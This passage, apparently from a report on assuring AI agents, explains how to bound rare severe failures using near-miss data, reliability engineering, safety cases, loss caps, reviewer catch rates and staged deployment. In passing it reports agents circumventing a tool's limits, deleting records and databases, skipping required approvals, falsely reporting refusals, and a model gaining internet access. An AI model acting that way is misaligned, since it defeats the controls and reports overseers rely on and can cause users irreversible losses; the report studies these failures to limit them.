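Near misses and crashes can also have different causes. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, analysed recordings from about 100 cars fitted with cameras and sensors. Near misses were 10 to 15 times as common as crashes. Drivers braked or swerved in 382 conflicts with a vehicle ahead, and five of those ended in a crash. They did nothing in nine conflicts, and all nine ended in a crash. A driver who fails to notice danger therefore has crashes without the near misses that would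 have given warning.

Guo and colleagues don't think this rules out using near-crashes to study what makes driving dangerous, such as drowsiness or icy roads. Adding near-crashes made their estimates of each factor's danger more precise but consistently too low. That error is tolerable when comparing human drivers with one another, but more serious when comparing people with machines, because the two may differ most in what they fail to notice.

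Later work has not settled how severe crashes can be before near misses become unreliable substitutes for them. Jonasson, in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, applied extreme value methods to the same recordings and found a "severe discrepancy" between near-crashes and crashes in which a car struck the one ahead. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) graded 2,000 near-crashes from a larger study by severity. It supports using near-crashes to study moderate and severe events, but leaves extreme crashes to future research.

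A conversion rate from one place may also fail in another. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, compared ten years of crash records with hard-braking data from Google's Android Auto. Roads with more hard braking had more crashes in both Virginia and California, but the coefficient linking braking to crashes was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the model uses natural logarithms, ten times as much hard braking goes with about 70% more crashes in Virginia and 5% more in California. Hard braking can help either state choose which roads to inspect first, but California can't use Virginia's coefficient to predict its own crashes.

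### The dispute over Heinrich's ratio

In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, proposed that out of 330 workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers have drawn this ratio as a triangle ever since, and many took it to mean that preventing minor accidents would reduce major ones in proportion.

The evidence for Heinrich's ratio is poor. Fred Manuele, a safety specialist, objected that Heinrich had changed the ratio in later editions without explanation and that the original files no longer exist, according to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*. In *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011), Manuele treats the belief that fewer accidents mean proportionately fewer severe injuries as a myth. Another safety writer, Dave Rebbitt, argues that managing minor incidents reduces only minor incidents, and that ratios vary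 too widely between industries and companies for any one to apply generally (summarised in ISHN's *A new view of the great safety pyramid*).

Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, distinguish two claims that people often conflate: that minor accidents outnumber severe ones in a triangular pattern, and that both have similar causes. Prevention would work as the managers hoped only if the causes were shared. Suppose 250 of a factory's 330 accidents are cuts from hand tools, which never cause a major injury, and 80 are falls from ladders, one of which causes the only major injury. Better gloves could halve the total number of accidents without preventing that injury, even if the factory's ratio had been accurate before the gloves were introduced.

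A developer can make the same mistake with an agent. Fixing hundreds of formatting errors will lower its failure count but won't make it less likely to delete the wrong database.

### Blocked commands, reversed transactions and changes caught in review

A company that runs agents can count the dangerous commands that a filter blocks, the transactions that staff reverse, and the changes outside the task that a reviewer catches. In each case, something stopped or repaired the failure. To estimate the rate of severe failures, the company also needs to know how often such failures are neither stopped nor repaired.

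For a filter that catches a fraction c of dangerous commands, the number that get through is

missed = blocked × (1 − c) / c

If the filter has blocked 1,000 dangerous commands, about 10 others have got through if its catch rate c is 99%, and about 111 if c is 90%. Testers can't work out c from the count of blocked commands, which falls both when the agent improves and when the filter gets worse. They can measure c by sending known dangerous commands through the filter in a copy of the system. If it blocks all of 300 independent commands, c is at least 99% at 95% confidence, though only for commands like those in the test. The count of blocked commands also misses cases where an agent finds a way around the filter, as Claude did with its web-fetching tool.

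Reversed transactions are harder to interpret, because fewer reversals can mean more harm. A clerk who pays the wrong supplier may notice within the hour and recall the money. If an agent makes the same mistake and nobody notices until the right supplier complains a month later, the money may be gone. The company should count every wrong payment it discovers, and record separately how many it recovered and how long each took to discover.

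Two reviewers who check the same runs independently can estimate how many unauthorised changes they both missed. Suppose one finds 40 changes, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%. If the second reviewer also found 60% of all the unauthorised changes, then those 30 imply a total of 50. Together the reviewers found 46, so they both missed about four. The estimate is too low if some changes are hard for anyone to spot, and those may well include the most harmful ones.

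### Why incident counts are not rates

Public databases collect news reports of harm involving AI. The number of reports is a product of three quantities:

reports = failure rate × exposure × share of failures that get reported

Suppose reports of agents deleting customers' data rise from 10 a year to 40 while use of the agents grows tenfold. If the share of failures that gets reported has stayed the same, the failure rate has fallen by 60%. But if journalists have lost interest and that share has dropped to a quarter of what it was, the failure rate has risen by 60%.

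*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how informative such counts are, using driverless cars because companies testing them in California must report both collisions and mileage. Monthly incident counts in the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports, had a correlation of only 0.12 with the state's collision counts. The paper also uses each source separately to sort each month into one of six phases, from no known incidents to rare and under control. The two sources gave the same phase in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

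Adjusting for mileage also changed the apparent trend. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to decline, though not by a statistically significant amount.

Deepfakes have no measure of exposure equivalent to mileage, so Abraham and colleagues estimated it from the number of GitHub users who had starred eight popular deepfake tools. Reported incidents surged in 2023, but after adjustment for exposure and media attention, the main increase began in March 2022. The adjustment is rough because a star records that someone bookmarked a tool, not how many deepfakes they made with it.

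A company can do better with its own agents because it can log every run and every irreversible action. It still has to look for failures equally thoroughly each month. Otherwise the agent will appear to get worse when a new monitoring tool catches more failures, or to improve when busy reviewers miss some.

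## Evidence from design and from earlier knowledge

Regulators license nuclear reactors and certify airliners at failure rates too low to confirm by counting failures or near misses. They rely partly on how engineers built the equipment and how similar equipment has performed. Much of this evidence depends on people understanding the software, which is difficult with a learned model, but some of it still applies to the ordinary programs around the model.

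### Simple functions with modest targets

A reactor protection system monitors temperatures, pressures and flows, and shuts the reactor down if any leaves its safe range. The function is easy, but failure could be catastrophic. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety equipment, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how rarely they must fail. Ladkin combines these levels with the rule of three to calculate how much failure-free running would demonstrate each level at 95% confidence.

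| Level | Failure rate per demand, below | Clean demands needed | Failure rate per hour in continuous use, below | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million (34,000 years) |

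The per-demand columns apply to a protection system, because it acts only when something has gone wrong. A reactor's protection system can have a modest reliability target because it is needed so rarely. If it is needed once a year and fails on one demand in 1,000, it will leave the reactor unprotected about once in a thousand years. A payment agent with the same failure rate would misdirect 10,000 of its 10 million payments a year.

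Protection software also suits statistical testing because it returns to the same initial state after each demand, so one demand can't affect the next. An agent can meet this condition if it starts each invoice with no memory of the others. Two of Ladkin's other conditions are harder to meet. Testers must detect every failure, and the mix of inputs must be identical to the mix in real use. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its critical job, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. If that combination never occurred in past use, even a very long record without failures doesn't show what will happen when a new user's equipment sends it.

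Engineers can often rule out such surprises in simple software by other means. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, considers a function that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags. It has 134 million possible inputs, all of which a 32-core computer could try within a day. When there are too many inputs to try, engineers can read the code and see, for example, that a line comparing a temperature with a limit works the same way at 301 degrees as at 302.

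A language model that reads invoices has far too many possible inputs to test them all, and its billions of weights give engineers no comparable reason to expect it to treat similar invoices alike. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a question can make a harmful answer far more likely. If 3,000 test cases represent real use and the model passes them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is the same as for the reactor program. But engineers know much less about how the model will handle cases unlike those 3,000.

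Even for reactor software, experts have disagreed about how much weight to give evidence of good design. The main protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, runs about 100,000 lines of code, and its original target was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) recounts that nuclear experts could not agree that the quality of the development and the analysis of the code justified that figure. A review then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler, hard-wired system could also shut the reactor down. Regulators accepted the software on that basis, and extensive statistical testing came only after the reactor was licensed. Littlewood's account describes a test large enough to support the original target, but Bishop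 and colleagues say only that testing supported the looser one.

According to Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, IEC 61508 sets a failure rate for the whole safety function but does not require anyone to demonstrate the software's share of it. The standard recommends development methods instead. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, object that there is no scientific basis for converting a set of methods into a failure rate. An agent developer who follows every recommended method has reason to expect fewer faults, but can't say how many fewer failures will result.

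### Multiplying the failure rates of two systems

If two systems each fail on one demand in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail on one demand in a million. A few thousand tests of each system would then seem to support a claim that would otherwise take three million tests.

Butler and Finelli, who had shown that flight software would need impossibly long tests, also rejected combining several versions of a program as a way to avoid those tests. In their example, three versions vote on every output, and each version is wrong once in a million executions. If the program runs once a second and the versions fail independently, the voted system has about a 1 in 90 million chance of failing in an hour. If their failures coincide, the chance could be as high as 1 in 100. Assuming independence can therefore lower the estimate by a factor of up to a million.

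Testing can't establish that two versions fail independently at such low rates. Suppose they fail together once in 10 million hours, hundreds of times more often than independence would predict. A test lasting 100 years would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Measuring the rate of joint failures takes as long as the whole-system test that engineers wanted to avoid.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption on programs that fail often enough to measure. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked separately, using the same specification, and each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and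 compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

Of the 27 versions, six never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on some inputs, eight versions failed at once. If the versions had failed independently at the average rate of 0.0007 that Butler and Finelli report, the chance of even one such input in the whole experiment would have been less than one in a trillion. The statistical test rejected independence at 99% confidence. Some inputs were harder to handle, and when Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar.

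Burns and Littlewood point out in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* that even in this experiment, voting among three versions improved reliability considerably on average. But it is hard to work out how much voting has improved the reliability of one particular system.

Interest in the method has revived because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). But copies of one model have much more in common than 27 students do. If a company uses a second model to check the payment agent's work, it should measure the share of the agent's actual errors that the checker misses, because the checker's error rate on ordinary payments may be much lower.

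### Pairing a complex system with a simple one

Sizewell B's backup suggested a better way to justify multiplying probabilities. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider a complex channel A, which will certainly fail sometimes, and a channel B so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it has no fault that could ever cause a critical failure. Either channel can bring the system to a safe state, so the system fails only if both do.

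Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. If B is perfect, the system can't fail. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does, so

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

The multiplication is valid because whether B is perfect is a fixed property of the program. A difficult demand can make A more likely to fail, but it can't change whether B contains a fault.

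For the payment agent, channel B could be a short program that blocks any payment to an account that isn't on an approved list. Suppose the agent tries to pay an unlisted account once in 100,000 payments, and there is a 1% chance that the program is faulty. Money then reaches an unlisted account in at most 1 in 10 million payments. The calculation doesn't cover payments to the wrong supplier on the list, and it assumes that the agent can't send money by another route or edit the list.

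Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them may have a common cause. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the company understood the hazards well. If it did, p_A is 1 in 10,000 and p_B is 1 in 1,000. If it didn't, p_A is 1 in 100 and p_B is 1 in 10. Multiplying the average of p_A by the average of p_B gives about 1 in 84,000. The correct calculation multiplies them within each case and then averages the results, which gives about 1 in 10,000, roughly eight times as high.

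### Proving the software around a model

A mathematical proof can be strong evidence that a simple program is perfect. Engineers state a property precisely and prove that the program has it for every permitted input, so the result covers rare inputs as well as common ones. Such proofs used to take a lot of work. Verifying the kernel (the core) of the seL4 operating system took 20 person-years.

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). In some cases, Claude first had to patch bugs it had found. A separate program can check every step of such a proof, so users don't have to trust Claude's reasoning, though they still have to check that the proven property is the one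 they need.

For example, one of the results establishes that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That removes a common cause of crashes and security holes. The result doesn't cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs, or show that the test programs compute the right answers.

Proofs of this kind suit the software around an agent. Engineers could prove that a payment gateway never sends money to an unlisted account, whatever text the model produces, even if the model is mistaken or deliberately trying to cause harm. The guarantee would still depend on the list being right and on the hardware working as described.

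Proving that the model itself chooses the right supplier is much harder. Engineers would need a formal definition of the right supplier for every invoice, including ambiguous and forged ones, and if they could write one, they might not need the model. Narrower properties have been proved for small neural networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues did this for experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each, whose inputs were a few numbers such as distance and speed. A language model has billions of weights and accepts any text. The 123 libraries are therefore good evidence that proof is becoming practical for ordinary code, but almost no evidence about what a model will do.

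### Starting from prior confidence

Engineers who have proved part of a system correct, or built many similar systems, know something about its reliability before testing starts. Bayesian inference expresses that knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with test results. But an expert can seldom justify a complete prior, and when a test produces no failures, the answer may depend heavily on parts of the prior that the expert chose without evidence.

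Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs the expert can defend. It uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable answer. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a program has no dangerous fault, and therefore has a failure rate of zero, but have no idea what the rate would be if it did have one. They then run n = 10,000 representative trials without a failure.

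Let θ be the prior confidence of 0.9, and z the failure rate if there is a fault. Bishop and colleagues' formula for the expected failure rate then reduces to

(1 − θ) × z(1 − z)^n / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − z)^n)

The worst value of z is slightly over 1 in 10,000, which gives an expected failure rate of 3.9 in a million. If z were much larger, the trials would almost certainly have exposed the fault, and if it were much smaller, the fault would do little harm. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of prior confidence. The last column applies each rate to 10 million payments a year, at $20,000 per failure.

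| Prior confidence in a zero failure rate | Worst-case expected rate after 10,000 clean trials | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.37 in a million | $74,000 |
| 90% | 3.9 in a million | $790,000 |
| 50% | 28 in a million | $5.6 million |
| 10% | 110 in a million | $22 million |

Raising the prior confidence from 90% to 99% lowers the worst-case rate about as much as 90,000 more clean trials would. At $1.84 a run, those trials would cost about $166,000, so the company has a financial incentive to find an expert who is 99% confident.

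The estimate also depends on making the worst assumption about z. If all failure rates of a faulty program are treated as equally likely, the expected rate after a clean trial is about 1 in 900 million, some 3,500 times lower than the worst case. This is because nearly all those rates are so high that the program would have failed early in the trial, so a clean result appears to remove almost all the doubt. The assumption may seem cautious because it makes the average failure rate 50% before the trial. Strigini and Povyakalo also warn about priors that look pessimistic before the test.

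Predictions over long periods depend even more on the prior. Strigini and Povyakalo calculate the worst-case chance that a system that has run without failing will do so for as long again. With 90% prior confidence in a zero failure rate, that chance is about 97%. For a year of 10 million payments, a thousand times longer than the trial, it falls to 90.1%, so the trial has added almost nothing to the original 90%.

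#### Where the 90% could come from

To estimate the probability that a program has no dangerous faults, an expert could check how many earlier programs, built and verified in the same way by the same organisation, turned out to have none. Strigini and Povyakalo note that even this count is uncertain, since some faults may not have shown up yet. They also doubt that experts can judge such probabilities by instinct. Weather forecasters and bookmakers become good at it because they soon learn whether they were right, but software experts rarely find out a program's true failure rate.

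A figure of 90% might be reasonable for a short blocking program with a proof, but it would be hard to defend for a learned model. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, by Zhao, Strigini and colleagues, observes that machine learning rules out most of the established ways of gaining such assurance. The available evidence is also discouraging, since models from all six families that Khurdi tested damaged records on the same office task.

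Engineers might more plausibly claim 90% confidence that an agent's failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. After 10,000 clean trials, the worst-case expected rate is about 14 in a million. More clean trials could never bring it below 10 in a million, because nothing in the stated belief supports a lower rate. Such a belief is also of little use without testing. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, an expert is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 2,000 demands. Before any tests, the worst-case rate is about 1 in 95, because the expert's remaining 1% doubt allows for a system that always fails. Just 50 clean demands are enough to improve it to about 1 in 1,750.

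#### Driverless cars, deaths and updates

Zhao and colleagues considered cars that their makers intend to be 100 times safer than human drivers. They calculated how many miles without a death would give 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the makers had met their goal would need 69 million miles, and one who was only 10% confident would need 476 million. For an assessor who starts at 50% confidence, the formula gives about 273 million, nearly the same as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

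A single death makes the 90% confidence much less useful. By the same formula, the required distance rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The assessor has said only that the death rate is probably below the makers' goal, not how far below. On the most pessimistic reading, safe cars would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that these cars aren't safe. If the prior confidence is that the rate is exactly zero, one failure disproves that claim. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage, because engineers who had believed a product free of dangerous faults would normally withdraw it and look for the cause.

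Zhao and colleagues also apply the method to software updates. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed. This is because the assessment of the old version started from 90% confidence that it had met the makers' goal, while the assessment of the new one starts only from the weaker assurance that it is probably no worse.

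Attempts at caution can make a claim too optimistic. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds that records showing when a car's safety monitor failed, but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger, can support dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors use them conservatively. An agent's log should therefore distinguish a job left unfinished from a payment to the wrong account.

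*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that doubt about whether tests are independent eventually reduces confidence as the number of consecutive failure-free tests grows. A very long run of successes may mean that the system is safe, or only that each success makes the next more likely. An occasional isolated failure can help to rule out the second explanation.

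### Safety cases

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence in one argument. It starts with a main claim, for example that the payment agent will lose less than $1 million a year, and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. A proof might show that the gateway blocks unlisted accounts, a trial might put an upper bound on how often the agent confuses listed suppliers, and company records might show that the trial resembled real business. The case also has to justify the assumptions that connect these claims.

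Ashmore gives an example of how one unsupported number can distort the whole argument. A system fails if one part fails (a probability of 1 in 100,000) or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup's failure probability is 1 in 100. If analysts assume that the program practically never fails, they will try to improve the separate part. But if they can justify only a failure probability of 1 in 100 for the program, the program and backup will both fail with a probability of 1 in 10,000, assuming independence. That is ten times the separate part's failure probability, so the analysts should have worked on the program or its backup.

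*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes conservative Bayesian inference as one way to support a claim about a driverless car. It finds that the method could make the necessary testing feasible if confidence is already fairly high. The safety case therefore has to show where that confidence comes from.

Waymo sets out its approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023). The company's main claim is that its cars pose no unreasonable risk, and it supports this with evidence about the vehicle's design, how it drives, and how the company runs the service. The crash record has since supported the company's judgement about injuries, but the school-bus recall showed that its release process had missed or underestimated at least one hazard.

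OpenAI adopted safety cases after a research model gained limited internet access in September 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes them as evidence-based safety arguments. The company now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment.

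The lack of internet access is evidence from design. The containment tests search adversarially for weaknesses, so finding none puts no upper bound on the chance of escape. The result is even weaker evidence if the model doing the testing might conceal a weakness it could use later.

The most common criticism of safety cases is that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, who ran the 27-program experiment with Knight, makes this argument in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people preparing it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown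 successfully for about 30 years.

The same bias could affect an AI company that writes and approves its own safety cases while competitors are releasing models. One remedy is to have independent reviewers look for reasons the argument might fail, known as defeaters. Salako and Muhammad cite Assurance 2.0, a method that requires safety cases to address defeaters explicitly.

Safety cases also often don't state how confident their writers are. Bishop and colleagues say it was unclear at Sizewell B how confident the assessors were in the figure of 1 in 1,000, or how confident the regulator needed to be. IEC 61508 gives no guidance on this. If the company with the payment agent states its 90% confidence, a reviewer who is only 50% confident can redo the calculation and get a failure rate seven times as high.

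## Limiting the harm and increasing use in stages

The payment agent's batch error costs $50 million because the agent can send $50 million. The company would need tens of millions of error-free payments to show that the error is rare. It could instead ask its bank to refuse any instruction worth more than $100,000. The error might still happen as often, but each one would cost at most a five-hundredth as much.

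### How a cap on loss shortens the test

Let L be the most that one failure can cost, N the number of payments in a year, and T the expected loss the company will accept in that year. After n clean payments, the upper bound on the year's expected loss is 3NL/n. Setting that equal to T gives

n = 3NL / T

The table uses 10 million payments a year and an acceptable loss of $1 million.

| Most that one failure can cost | Clean payments needed | Cost at $1.84 a run |
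|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 1.5 billion | $2.8 billion |
| $1 million | 30 million | $55 million |
| $100,000 | 3 million | $5.5 million |
| $20,000 | 600,000 | $1.1 million |
| $1,000 | 30,000 | $55,000 |

The length of the test is proportional to the cap, so a cap 500 times lower makes the test 500 times shorter. The company still has to trust the cap, but that is easier than trusting the agent because the cap is ordinary code that compares two numbers, and engineers can prove such code correct.

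Caps also create ongoing work for staff, who have to handle the payments that exceed them. If one payment in 1,000 is worth more than $100,000, staff would have about 27 a day to approve.

### Spending and volume limits

L has to cover all the harm one fault can do before somebody stops it. A cap on each order would not have saved Knight Capital, whose orders were all small. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's order, Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up. But the limit was not connected to the software sending the orders, so they kept going out.

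A limit on total spending can fail even when it is connected. If the payment agent's ordinary payments average $20,000, it sends about $550 million a day. Any daily limit has to be higher than that, so a $50 million batch error would pass under it. A limit on each instruction would catch the error, unless the agent responded to a refusal by splitting the payment into smaller ones. Claude got around the limits of its web-fetching tool, so this is a realistic worry. A daily limit for each supplier would make splitting less useful.

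### Narrow permissions and a restricted operating domain

Khurdi's records of damage by office agents show what removing a tool can prevent. On one task, Mistral Small 24B did damage in 12 of 16 runs. In nine of those runs, it deleted a service record that it should have left alone. Only one tool could delete such records, so removing that tool would have prevented all nine deletions.

The forbidden change on Khurdi's main task is harder to prevent this way. The agent made it through an update tool that Khurdi lists as reversible and medium severity, because anyone can set the field back afterwards. However, nobody can restore the approval that the agent skipped. A company that withheld only the tools marked irreversible would have left this one available. The company would need a narrower rule, such as a database that rejects the change unless the board's approval is on file.

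Restricting a car's operating domain can make accidents less severe by limiting its speed. In Popov and colleagues' model, a serious accident can happen only above 15 metres a second (about 34 mph). They based that threshold on statistics for collisions between cars, in which severe injuries become likely above that speed. Staying below it doesn't protect pedestrians in the same way. For example, the Cruise robotaxi that pinned a woman underneath it in San Francisco was only pulling over to the curb.

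Al-Refai and colleagues explain that under ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for such hazards, a system must have a defined domain, detect when it has left that domain, and then fall back to something safe. Both the detection and the fallback can fail. A routing error put a Waymo on a freeway that it was not qualified to use, and in the San Francisco power cut, the fallback of stopping in place blocked the intersections.

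### Delays and backups

A delay before an action takes effect helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Suppose people take m hours on average to notice a mistake, and their chance of noticing it in the next hour stays the same however long they have missed it. The share of mistakes still unnoticed after a delay of d hours is then e^(−d/m). With a 24-hour delay, that share is 5% if m is 8 hours and 72% if m is 72 hours.

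In a bank theft in February 2016, staff caught one payment in time but acted too late on others. Thieves used the credentials of Bangladesh's central bank to request transfers of nearly $1 billion from its account in New York. Reuters reported that a bank handling a $20 million transfer questioned the misspelling "fandation", and the $20 million was recovered. Another $81 million reached Manila. Requests to stop those payments reached the bank there on a public holiday, and the money was gone by the time staff acted.

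Backups make lost data recoverable, as they did for Jason Lemkin when Replit's agent emptied his database. But companies often find out whether their backups work only when they need them. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, deleted the main database by mistake. None of the company's regular backup methods had worked properly, and it recovered from a copy that an engineer happened to have made six hours earlier.

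Testing a backup takes far less work than testing an agent. A company that restores its database every night for 300 nights without a failure can put an upper bound of 1% on the chance that a restore fails. If restores fail independently of what the agent does, at most 1% of its deletions are permanent. That assumption does not hold if the agent has permission to delete the backups too.

### Harms that are faster than a halt order

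OpenAI reported in November 2026 that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company built the system for work on its own frontier models, but the figure is a useful point of comparison for any agent.

The payment agent ordinarily makes about 11 payments in 35 seconds, worth about $220,000 in total. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, so it would still have lost almost $6 million even with a halt within 35 seconds. A single command can delete a database or publish a password in less than a second, and the batch error needs only one instruction. A halt order can't arrive in time to prevent harms like these, so only a limit that acts beforehand will help.

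The 35-second halt time is also measured from when someone gives the order, so it excludes the time needed to notice and understand the problem. Knight's losses continued for about 45 minutes because staff didn't understand what was happening, and Anthropic took ten weeks to find the false murder tip in its logs. Cutting the halt time to one second would have made almost no difference in either case.

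### How many errors reviewers catch

Human approval limits harm if the reviewer catches the mistake. If reviewers catch a fraction c of an agent's failures, the failure rate that remains is

residual rate = failure rate × (1 − c)

Researchers have measured c by planting errors in several kinds of routine work. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

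In Raymond Panko's *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), students looked for errors planted in a spreadsheet. Students working alone found 63% of them, and groups of three found 83%. In a 2018 trial by Douglass and colleagues, nurses prepared drugs in a simulated emergency. Nurses checking alone noticed a wrong vial 54% of the time and a wrong dose 9% of the time. When a second nurse also checked, the figures rose to 100% and 33%.

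The payment agent's two faults together cost an expected $52 million a year. The table applies the measured rates to that loss.

| Where the rate was measured | Share caught | Expected loss left a year |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose, one nurse | 9% | $47 million |
| Wrong vial, one nurse | 54% | $24 million |
| Spreadsheet errors, one student | 63% | $19 million |
| Tools in 1% of pictures | 70% | $16 million |
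| Spreadsheet errors, three students | 83% | $9 million |
| Tools in half of pictures | 93% | $4 million |

A $100,000 cap on each instruction would leave losses of about $2.1 million, even without a reviewer. Approval is worth having because it removes 70% of the loss, but it can't replace a cap when the worst failure is this expensive.

Reviewers would probably catch the payment agent's errors at lower rates than these, because people tend to miss more as errors get rarer, and the agent's errors are a thousand times rarer than the tools in the 1% condition. Spending one minute reviewing each payment would also take about 80 full-time staff.

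Reviewers do much better when they have fewer payments to check. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the misdirected payments all involve suppliers who have just changed their bank accounts. Payments to these suppliers make up one in 1,000, or 27 a day, and the agent gets 1% of them wrong. One person could check them all in half an hour and would see an error about every four days. If that person caught 70% of the errors, the loss from misdirected payments would fall from $2 million a year to $600,000.

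The company can measure its own catch rate by adding fake bad payments to those its reviewers check, as airports add images of weapons to baggage scans. Adding two a day for 250 working days would measure a rate of 70% to within about four percentage points. Reviewers would also see bad payments more often, which may keep them alert.

A reviewer also needs to see the action itself, not only the agent's summary, because the agent may report a refusal that never happened, as in some of Khurdi's runs.

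### Staged deployment as a test

Limits make each failure cheaper, and a company can then collect evidence from real use while keeping exposure small. After n clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n. If the next stage adds N trials, the expected number of failures in it at that bound is

3N / n

A company that has run n trials and tolerates k expected severe failures per stage can therefore add kn/3 trials, which multiplies its total by g = 1 + k/3. It can double its total at each stage if k is 3, but can add only 10% if k is 0.3. Going from 3,000 trials to 30 million, a 10,000-fold increase, takes ln(10,000)/ln(g) stages, rounded up.

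The tolerance applies to an agent with the highest failure rate the record allows. The company can also estimate how many failures an agent with a fixed failure rate p would cause before being stopped. A stage that begins after n trials goes ahead only if all n were clean, which has probability e^(−pn). It then adds (g − 1)n trials, with (g − 1)np failures on average. Summed over the stages, the expected number of failures is about (g − 1)/ln(g) for any p high enough that the agent fails at some stage, but not so high that it fails during the first trial. If the company discovers failures d stages late, the total is g^d times as large.

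| Failures tolerated per stage | Growth per stage | Stages from 3,000 to 30 million | Failures before stopping, if noticed by the end of the stage | If noticed three stages late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 14 | 1.4 | 11.5 |
| 1 | 33% | 33 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 10% | 97 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.03 | 1% | 926 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When people notice failures promptly, slow growth prevents less than half a failure on average, because a bad agent has to fail about once before anyone can tell it is bad, however carefully the company proceeds. Slow growth matters much more when people notice failures late. With monthly stages and failures that take three months to appear, doubling use at each stage causes about eight times as many failures as increasing it by 10%. But the 97 monthly stages needed at 10% growth would take eight years, so most companies would do better to find failures sooner.

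The severity of failures affects the schedule even more. If one failure costs $20,000, doubling the number of trials at each stage gives an expected loss of $60,000 per stage at the upper bound on the failure rate. If one costs $50 million, keeping to the same $60,000 limits growth to 0.04% per stage, and reaching 30 million trials takes about 23,000 stages. Capping the loss from each failure therefore allows use to grow faster for the same expected loss.

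The bound from earlier stages applies to the next stage only if the conditions are similar. Waymo had a good record on city streets, but its cars still had incidents that led California to bar them from freeways. When a system moves into new conditions, a new count starts for any risks those conditions add.

### Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals

Utah has been running a staged deployment of this kind since January 2026. Doctronic, a health technology company, uses an AI system to renew prescriptions. The patient pays $4, proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about their health. The system either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor.

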